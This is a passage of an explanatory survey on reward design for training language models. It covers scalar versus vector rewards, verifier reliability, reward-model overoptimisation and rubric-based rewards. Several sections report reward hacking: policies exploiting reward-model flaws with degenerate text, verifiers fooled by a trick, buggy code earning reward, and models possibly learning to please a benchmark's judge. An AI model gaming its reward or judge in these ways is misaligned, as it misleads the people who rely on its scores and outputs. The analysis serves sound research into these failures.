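They first considered tasks with several objectives, where the ranking of policies depends on the average return for each criterion. They proved that a Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out ranking policies by their worst criterion or by how many thresholds they meet. It also rules out maximising one criterion while keeping another above a minimum, and setting strict priorities, where a lesser criterion only breaks ties.

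Markov rewards also cannot fully capture caution about risk. Many people would prefer a guaranteed payoff of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this caution by applying a function such as a logarithm to the payoff, so that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can have this effect on the total return for every conceivable trajectory, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, but a Markov reward does not depend on past earnings.

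Modal tasks depend on what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. One example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. A cleaning robot can follow this instruction without ever going back, as long as it avoids places it couldn't leave. Engineers could list those places in one building and penalise the robot for entering them, but another building would need another list. Skalse and Abate proved that any modal task has a suitable reward in any single environment. No single reward works in all environments, unless the task can be expressed without the modal condition.

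### When a finished answer earns one reward

These results are less of a problem for essays and medical advice because language-model training usually assigns one reward to a finished answer. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) and *Meta-Aligner* (2026), for example, each criterion has its own reward function, which scores the complete response. A program can then combine the scores in any way before training uses them, such as by taking the lowest or multiplying them.

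The same approach solves the waiter's problem by giving a reward of 1 at the end for serving two different dishes. It also solves the gambling problem if the reward is the square root of the final payoff. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24, while the gamble is worth half the square root of 11, or 1.66.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception to their result on risk, and this exception explains why this works. In a tree-shaped environment, where different choices never lead to the same state, a reward can apply any function to the total return. Text generation is tree-shaped because the state includes every token so far. Skalse and Abate give the exception little weight because designers would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward might not work in a different one. This objection is serious for robots but weaker for language models, which always add each token to the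 end of the text in the same way.

Modal tasks are harder to fix because the finished text may not contain enough information. For example, if a coding assistant must keep all its changes reversible, a judge who sees that it deleted a file still needs to know whether there was a backup.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that a designer can avoid the limits of weighted sums by combining the criteria at the end of an episode, but they describe three drawbacks. The reward arrives only once per episode, which slows learning. The agent may need to track its scores on each criterion so far, because the best next action can depend on them. This kind of reward also works only for someone who wants to combine the criteria within each episode and then average the results, not for someone who wants to average each criterion across episodes before combining them.

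The first two drawbacks matter less for chatbots, because they usually receive only one reward per answer and their earlier text is always part of the state. A demanding way of combining criteria can still remove the training signal. For example, if the reward is the lower of two scores and each summary GRPO samples is either precise or simple but not both, every reward is 0. Some researchers give language models more detailed feedback. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) describes a method that uses a vector reward and estimates the value of each objective separately at every token.

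### Unknown weights, changing weights and limits on averages

Designers can combine the criteria in advance only if they know how much each one matters, and users often disagree about that. Suppose some of the hospital's patients are doctors, who give accuracy a weight of 0.9, while the other patients give it 0.2. The precise policy is worth 0.9 to the doctors but only 0.2 to the others. If the hospital keeps both the precise and simple policies and lets each patient choose, the doctors still get 0.9 and the others get 0.8. Any patient whose preferences fit a weighted sum gets at least 0.5. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* takes this approach with language models, using a small portfolio of models to serve users with many different weights.

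Even if designers know the right weights during training, those weights may change later, as they did for the car when fuel prices rose. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises the usual practice of training on a combined reward because each new set of weights requires retraining. Engineers who have stored the separate scores can recalculate the rewards for old answers without asking the judges again, but they still have to update the policy. *One Model for All* (2026) proposes training a single model that can follow different preferences, using about as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

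Neither problem requires the learning algorithm to use a vector in every update. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most research on training language models for several objectives combines the rewards into a scalar. But designers need to keep the criteria separate as long as the weights might change.

Limits on averages are a more basic problem, because no reward for an individual answer can fully express them. In the hospital example, the coin toss earns the average of what the precise and simple policies earn, whatever reward the hospital gives each summary. If the hospital ranks policies by the lower of their two averages, the precise and simple policies are equally bad and the coin toss is better than both. A reward that matched this ranking would have to give the precise and simple policies the same average reward, but then the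 coin toss would earn that amount too, so no reward for individual summaries produces the ranking. The taxi firm that wanted its average safety margin to stay above zero has the same problem, which Bowling and colleagues trace to the independence axiom.

Researchers often describe such goals as constrained Markov decision processes. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that these have several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict which policies are allowed. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broader class of goals, which includes these constrained problems, cannot be expressed with a reward function that stays the same over time.

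A fixed reward can still come close to meeting several criteria in practice. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to refuse the most dangerous requests, but no more than 5% of requests overall. If requests vary in how dangerous they are, engineers can add a penalty for refusing and raise it until the refusal rate falls to 5%. The chatbot will then refuse only the requests whose danger outweighs the penalty. But if users start sending different requests, the same penalty may produce a refusal rate of 2% or 12%. The penalty also fails if the most dangerous tenth of requests are all equally dangerous. The company wants the chatbot to refuse half of these, but depending on its size, the penalty makes it best to refuse all of them, best to refuse none, or equally good to refuse any number.

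Skalse and Abate suggest training directly on a function of the averages, provided the function is smooth enough to have a gradient. If the hospital wants to maximise average accuracy multiplied by average readability, the gradient gives each criterion a weight equal to the current average of the other. When accuracy averages 0.8 and readability 0.2, the weights are 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for readability, so training concentrates on readability. As readability improves, the weights become more equal. Each summary still receives a single number in each update, but the weights used to calculate that number change during training. Engineers can work out these weights only if they have kept the scores for the two criteria separate.

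## The view that reliable checking is what matters

The debate between scalar and vector rewards is about how to combine scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Other researchers think it matters more whether those scores are right and how hard they are to get. On their view, a task with twenty criteria that a verifier can check quickly and accurately is better for training than a task with one criterion that nobody can check.

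### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of this view is a 2025 blog post by the AI researcher Jason Wei, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts by observing that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to propose but would take years to test.

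Many known problems are like sudoku in that a solution is easier to check than to find, and *RLVE* (2025) builds training environments from some of them. One is SAT, the problem of labelling each variable in a logical formula true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible labellings, but a program can check any one of them by reading through the formula once. Engineers can therefore train a model on SAT without writing a program that solves it.

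Wei's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and the table applies them to two examples:

| Property | What it requires | Maths problem with an answer key | Essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes | Readers often disagree |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | Yes | Only if nobody has to look up the facts |
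| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at the same time | Yes | Yes with an LLM judge, but expensive with people |
| Low noise | The result of the check closely follows quality | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach a right answer | Depends on the judge |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | No, an answer is right or wrong | Yes, if the judge grades consistently |

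The five properties don't include the number of criteria. An LLM judge can make essay grading fast and scalable, so the main problems with grading the essay are disagreement and noise. The maths problem lacks a continuous reward. Wei suggests averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems, which measures a model's progress but doesn't help GRPO rank several wrong answers to the same problem.

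People can also make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are writing an answer key for a maths competition and thorough tests for a programming exercise. This work may be slow, but people only have to do it once, and a program can then check any number of answers.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with the others, and we can't tell from them how much verifiability contributed. Wei doesn't define a scale for verifiability, so "proportional" is only a loose description.

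### Karpathy's comparison with Go

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in an August 2024 post called *RLHF is just barely RL*. He compares chatbots with AlphaGo, a program that learned to beat the best human Go players by playing games and being rewarded for winning. He imagines training AlphaGo with RLHF instead, using a reward model fitted to perhaps 100,000 human choices between pairs of board positions.

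Karpathy expects this to fail for two reasons. The first is that people's impressions of a position, which he calls a "vibe check", may be wrong about who is winning. The second, which he considers much worse, is that the reward model has learned from a limited set of positions and will by chance give very high scores to some unfamiliar, bad ones. Training would soon lead the policy to them. According to Karpathy, the same thing happens with chatbots, which may begin to answer prompts with strings like "The the the the the" because the reward model rates them as excellent. Engineers can add these answers to the reward model's training data, but the policy then finds other flaws, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

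The Go example is a thought experiment, and the Atari experiments from 2017 turned out better than it suggests. However, the researchers kept collecting new comparisons as the agents' behaviour changed, and a clip of a racing game is easier to judge than a position in Go.

Karpathy still thinks RLHF is useful, because most people find it easier to choose the best of several poems about paperclips than to write a good one. Here too, checking is easier than doing, although a person's judgement is a less reliable check than the result of a game. He argued that nobody had yet convincingly used "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because it is unclear what objective reward to give for summarising an article or telling a joke.

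In a later post, *Verifiability*, Karpathy listed three conditions for a task that AI can practise. The model must be able to start again and make many attempts, and an automated process must be able to reward each attempt. He uses these conditions to explain why language models have improved faster at maths and code than at creative or strategic work. However, The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that he has come to doubt reinforcement learning for language models, though he still wants them to learn from environments that respond to their actions.

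### DeepSeek's choice of reward

Five months after Karpathy's 2024 post, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described large-scale reinforcement learning on maths, code and logic. R1-Zero's rewards for accuracy and format had equal weights. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find and check it.

The DeepSeek researchers avoided neural reward models on these tasks because they had observed reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. With rule-based rewards alone, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

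For R1, the researchers used reward models on general requests, which have no answer key. They trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and one for safety on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labelled "safe" or "unsafe". But they used these rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because they found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, they describe large-scale training on tasks such as writing as an open challenge.

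That last stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of general requests, from 75.6 to 92.3, but its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. A short period of training on judged rewards therefore seems to have helped. However, a language model grades ArenaHard, and the researchers used the benchmark's prompt format to produce the comparisons for their helpfulness model, so some of the gain may reflect R1 learning to write the kind of answer that such a judge scores highly.

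R1 used the two kinds of reward on different tasks, so it is not a controlled comparison of them. It also didn't rely on programs for every check. To collect examples for another stage of training, it used a language model to compare some answers with a reference answer, which is much easier for a model than grading an essay.

### How training finds a judge's errors

Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because the judge made a mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with a simple case in which the score is the output's quality plus random noise. If both follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, then

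expected quality above average = score above average × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of quality and N is the variance of the noise. If V and N are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. If N is a quarter of V, the same answer is 1.6 points better.

Noise like this wastes some training but doesn't lower quality, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Systematic errors can lower quality, and Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned from data in which longer answers were always better. Training then lengthens answers well past the point where the extra length helps.

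Programs make mistakes too. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that rule-based verifiers reject correct answers, especially when the format is unusual. Training with a pass-or-fail verifier can still work despite many errors, as long as they are random. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the result of training depends on the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.7, and training still eliminates the wrong answers, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If the difference is negative, training makes wrong answers more common until they dominate.

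The difference between the rates at which a verifier accepts right and wrong answers can shrink during training if its errors are systematic. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, but also accepts wrong answers that use a certain trick. At first, 1% of wrong answers use the trick, so the difference is 0.99. Training then removes the other wrong answers until every remaining one uses the trick. The verifier now accepts everything, the difference is zero, and training no longer favours right answers over wrong ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory with weak sets of programming tests and found that wrong answers did not become more common on average, although nearly half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs.

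A reward of 0 or 1 also limits the harm a scoring error can do, because a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one. A reward model has no such ceiling, so it can score nonsense above any good answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many developers use only 0 and 1 in RLVR to make the verifier harder to hack. They also found that correcting the rewards for the verifier's error rates improved training.

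### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a policy trains against a reward model. They used the KL divergence to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point. This is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers from the starting policy gives a KL divergence of about 6.

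If d is the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the true reward by approximately

true reward = d(a − b ln d)

The starting policy has a true reward of zero. The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. A larger a means more improvement, and a larger b means the improvement ends sooner. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

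Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. The true reward then changes as follows:

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

The true reward peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, is zero. Here that means ln d = 1, so d is about 2.7. The true reward returns to zero where a = b ln d, which here means ln d = 2, so d is about 7.4. By then all the improvement is gone, but the reward model's own score may still be rising, so an engineer who watched only that score would not know when to stop.

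A better reward model delays the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak moves from 2.7 to 4.5 and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not give a better true reward at the same distance.

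Engineers can also retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × ln k to the true reward. At the peak in the example, two rounds would add 0.94. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

The "true" reward in these experiments came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people, because human comparisons would have cost too much. This model supplied the comparisons for training smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The curve therefore measures how training on one model's scores affects another model's scores. It leaves out cases in which people prefer an answer that only looks right. Since every reward came from a neural network, the experiments also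 cannot show whether rule-based rewards would have held up better.

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that engineers allow, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly in proportion to

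√min(ln M, K)

When K is smaller than ln M, allowing the policy to move further can improve it. Once K is larger than ln M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support more improvement, and further training risks making the policy worse. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify adding only about 2.3 to K. The exact limit also depends on how well comparisons for one prompt apply to others.

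To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. When the comparisons had no noise, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the best improvement for their smallest model. A formula with ln M instead of √ln M fit almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the general slowdown. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

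Engineers can use the 2026 paper to work out how far to train with a given amount of data, which the earlier formula did not allow. But the paper's true reward still comes from a model, and its experiments chose or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one with reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training for future work.

### Many easy checks or one hard one

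The main objection to dividing tasks by their number of criteria is that the number says little about how hard they are to check:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One criterion | The final answer to a competition maths problem | Whether a drug target is promising |
| Several criteria | A sudoku | An essay's accuracy, clarity and originality |

A simple program can check a sudoku against all 27 of its criteria, which are that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit once. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), which discusses training with proof checkers (programs that accept only valid proofs), gives the example of the claim "this drug target is promising". This claim has only one criterion, but nobody has yet found a way to put such a claim into a form that a proof checker could verify.

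The number of criteria can still affect how reliable a check is. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that many checks test only necessary conditions, so they can show that an answer is bad but not that it is good. A medical answer might have the right format, cite a real study and mention when to call an ambulance, but recommend the wrong drug. If nobody wrote a check for the drug, the answer would pass, even though each existing check was easy and correct. The more ways an answer can fail, the easier it is to leave one out, even with a long rubric. Even when a program runs the tests, a person has to decide what to test, and Keles, a blogger whose work Wei recommends, doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same software.

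Disagreement between people is harder to fix. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), no verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate on tasks where people disagree. Suppose every reader agrees that one essay is more accurate and another is clearer, but 60% prefer the accurate one overall and 40% prefer the clear one. Whichever essay the verifier picks, it will contradict at least 40% of readers. Sudoku has 27 criteria but avoids this problem because a solution has to meet all of them, so nobody has to decide which matter more.

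## The view that judgement can be divided into checkable criteria

Researchers who train models on rubrics hope to make medical advice and essays almost as easy to check as a sudoku. No program can decide whether advice about chest pain is good, but it is fairly easy to tell whether the advice says to call an ambulance. If enough small questions like this together measure the quality of the whole answer, a model can answer each one, a formula can combine the results, and training can proceed much as it does for mathematics.

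Dividing judgement into checkable criteria works only if the judge can assess the criteria more reliably than it could grade the whole answer, and if the criteria cover everything that matters.

### From a checklist to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at the data company Scale AI, using about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. Hiring experts to write a rubric for each prompt would have cost too much, so OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones. The model received a question and a reference answer, and was told to write 7 to 20 criteria depending on the question's complexity. Each criterion had to be one sentence that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. The models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question, close to the minimum.

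The writing model also put each criterion into a category. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety, important ones cover key reasoning, and optional ones cover helpful extras. Pitfalls are common mistakes. A language model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all criteria

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward on the same scale, however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded the pitfall criteria so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

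One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit doctors use for dissolved salts). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. The "full dose" answer calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it. The "cautious" answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

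| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains what the blood results mean | 0.3 | Yes | No |
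| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The cautious answer receives only a slightly higher reward. A lenient judge might give the full-dose answer credit for showing its steps, even though it never mentions the lower dose. That would raise its reward to 2.7 / 5.3, or 0.51, and training would favour an answer that recommends five times the reference dose. Under the instructions given to the writing model, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but the weighted average deducts only that criterion's share of the total weight, 19% here. Other ways of combining criteria can enforce the stricter rule.

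When there is only one criterion and a program checks it, the weight cancels out and the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward, so Gunjal and colleagues describe RLVR as a special case of their method. Their method may not be as reliable as RLVR, however, because the verifier in these experiments was a language model, GPT-4o mini, which can misjudge small questions as well as large ones.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version without the formula. The judge reads the answer with the whole rubric and its category labels, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. This removes the need to choose numerical weights but makes it harder to trace a low score to a particular criterion.

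### Dividing the judgement or informing the judge

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. Rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative to the comparison model's score.

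The HealthBench gain is harder to interpret because GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmark, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which could favour a policy trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model's answers improved.

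Letting the judge read the list of criteria and form its own overall score worked best, better than the weighted formula. This casts some doubt on the idea that dividing a judgement is what makes it reliable. The list may have helped mainly by telling the judge what a good answer to that question contains. That would also explain why Gunjal and colleagues got worse results with the same four criteria for every prompt (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness) than with rubrics written for each prompt. The four criteria also divide the judgement, but they contain no information about the particular question.

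To separate these explanations, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric runs in this comparison let the judge form the overall score:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Plain score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
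| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Without a reference answer, rubrics beat the reference-based score by only 0.3 points. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as a significant advantage, but other differences in their results are much larger. Rubrics that six models wrote without references scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote with references scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, although the training set-ups appear to be the same. The 0.3-point difference is therefore best treated as a tie. Showing the judge a good answer helped about as much as giving it a checklist, and both methods scored roughly 8 points above the plain score.

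The strongest evidence for rubrics is the 4.2-point gap between the reference-based score and the rubric written with a reference. Both rewards drew on the same reference answers, so turning an answer into explicit criteria seems to have helped. However, o3-mini wrote the rubric and may have added medical knowledge that was not in the reference answers.

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, so experts may not need to write a rubric for every prompt, though someone still has to supply good reference answers.

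Gunjal and colleagues also varied the contents of the rubric. Training on only the essential criteria produced a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full list, so the less important criteria seem to have helped. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, which suggests that the model's importance ratings added little.

Rubrics also helped weaker judges, though unevenly. The researchers collected 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version of each. Judges of every size picked the better version more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. When the judges supplied rewards for training, a rubric raised the resulting policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

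Graded criteria can also give GRPO more to learn from, because fewer groups of answers get identical scores. With a pass-or-fail reward, if each of eight answers has a 10% chance of passing, all eight get the same score about 43% of the time (0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸). *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training a small model to rewrite search queries at the investment company Vanguard. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria for a language model to apply. They combined the rubric score with a graded measure of how well each rewritten query found the right documents.

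The combined reward gave different scores within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and it improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7%. Because the search measure was also graded, these results can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

### The generation-verification gap

The judges in *Rubrics as Rewards* were separate from the policy, and the rubrics often came from more capable models. A more ambitious plan is to have a model judge its own work, which can improve the model only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Researchers call this difference in reliability the generation-verification gap. It resembles the asymmetry Wei described for sudoku, except that the verifier is a model whose judgement is approximate.

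Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the gap as

gap = average quality of the answer a model picks from N attempts − average quality of one attempt

They tested this on fiction with Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. It wrote N stories from the same prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story that won the most comparisons. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the measure of true quality and had it compare the picked stories with ordinary ones. The picked stories won more than half the time, even when N was 2. Their advantage grew with N and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter version of the model.

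When N is 2, the gap is the product of two quantities:

gap = average difference in quality × (chance that the judge picks the better answer − 0.5)

The judge's average chance of picking the better attempt gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. Suppose stories are scored from 0 to 1 for quality, two attempts differ by 0.2 on average, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time. The gap is then 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04, so letting the judge choose between two attempts raises average quality by 0.04. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealised training step on such comparisons also raises average quality in proportion to the gap.

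Under this formula, self-improvement stops when the gap is zero, which happens if all the attempts are equally good or the judge does no better than chance. If the judge tends to prefer the worse story, the gap is negative and training lowers quality. A positive gap at the start of training can disappear later, because the policy may start writing stories that its judge can't assess.

Motwani and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to compare stories on one criterion at a time. Suppose a judge decides which of two stories is better overall by weighing 13 criteria equally. Originality has only 1/13 of the weight, so differences on the other criteria can easily outweigh a difference in originality. If the stories are closely matched, an overall verdict gives about 1/13², or 1/169, as much information about originality as a direct comparison, so it would take about 169 overall verdicts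 to estimate the difference in originality equally precisely. This calculation assumes that the judge is equally sensitive to differences in quality in both kinds of comparison, and that the 13 criteria make up the whole of a story's quality.

### A new criterion every 100 steps

Motwani and colleagues used these ideas to train Qwen3-4B without human feedback or a stronger judge. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for each criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats. At first, the only criterion is whether a story follows the prompt. Training adds a new criterion every 100 steps until there are 13, including plot, character, dialogue and originality. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

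At step 250, for example, three criteria are active. Suppose a story beats five of the other seven on following the prompt, two on plot and six on character, which is the newest criterion. Its reward is

0.25 × 5/7 + 0.25 × 2/7 + 0.5 × 6/7 = 0.68

By the end of training, originality has a weight of 0.5 and each of the other 12 criteria has a weight of about 0.04.

The researchers trained models on one criterion alone for 200 steps. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. The researchers therefore chose to add a new criterion after 100 steps, before training on the old one did much harm.

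Training with a fixed rubric, where the judge scored each story against the full list of criteria, stopped improving the stories far sooner than training with a changing list. GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories over the original model's about 55–65% of the time, and this win rate levelled off within a few hundred steps while the training reward kept rising. With the changing list, the win rate kept improving past 1,000 steps and reached about 75%.

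Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the newly trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method is better than that one comes from language models, including GPT-5.2, which preferred it in 71.4% of direct comparisons.

Motwani and colleagues had changed two things at once, replacing scores with comparisons and adding the criteria gradually. Further experiments separated the effects and repeated the training on health questions:

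| Training method | Win rate in fiction against the original model | Improvement on HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores, with all criteria from the start | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Comparisons, with all criteria from the start | 69.6% | – |
| Scores, with criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Comparisons, with criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons accounted for most of the gain in fiction. On health questions, most of the gain came from adding the criteria gradually, and comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria are easier to check. A judge can tell whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer. It is harder to give a plot an absolute score for clarity than to say which of two plots is clearer, so dividing a judgement into criteria doesn't make every part equally checkable.

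The order of the criteria seems to matter little. The planned order went from basic skills to finer points of style, but three random orders did at least as well, with win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%.

The health results also qualify the finding that rubrics need to be specific to each prompt. Motwani and colleagues used the same 13 general criteria for every health question. Using them all from the start gave an improvement of 8.3%, well below the 13.5% from prompt-specific rubrics, consistent with the results of Gunjal and colleagues. Adding the criteria gradually and using comparisons raised the improvement to 14.6%. A general list can therefore work as well as prompt-specific ones, at least on this benchmark.

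### Turning comparisons into right and wrong answers

Other researchers have tried to make judged tasks more like mathematics by changing the form of the reward. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained a model to compare two pieces of writing. Before giving its scores, this judge wrote principles suited to the task and a critique based on them. During the judge's training, a program rewarded it for agreeing with people's recorded preferences. To train a writing model, the researchers then sampled a group of answers, picked one at random as a reference, and had the judge compare the others with it. An answer received +1 if it won and −1 otherwise, and this number served directly as the advantage.

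The reward now has the same form as the result of a maths check, but it is much less accurate. On two sets of writing comparisons, the judge agreed with the recorded preference 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A conventional reward model agreed 64.7% and 62.8% of the time. Even so, training with the judge raised scores on the team's own writing test from 1.23 to 3.84, compared with 2.83 for the reward model. A judge's accuracy on existing answers is evidently a poor predictor of how well a policy will learn from it.

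A separate reward model scored that test, so Jia and colleagues also asked people to compare models' answers to 166 prompts. These models had already learned from example answers. People preferred the model trained on comparisons 28 times and the one trained with a conventional reward model 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They saw no difference the other 120 times.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. Their model, trained at the Chinese company Baidu, reads a prompt with two existing answers, reasons about them and chooses the better one. A program then checks whether it chose the answer labelled as better in an existing preference dataset. The researchers hope that training the model to judge answers will also make it better at writing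 them.

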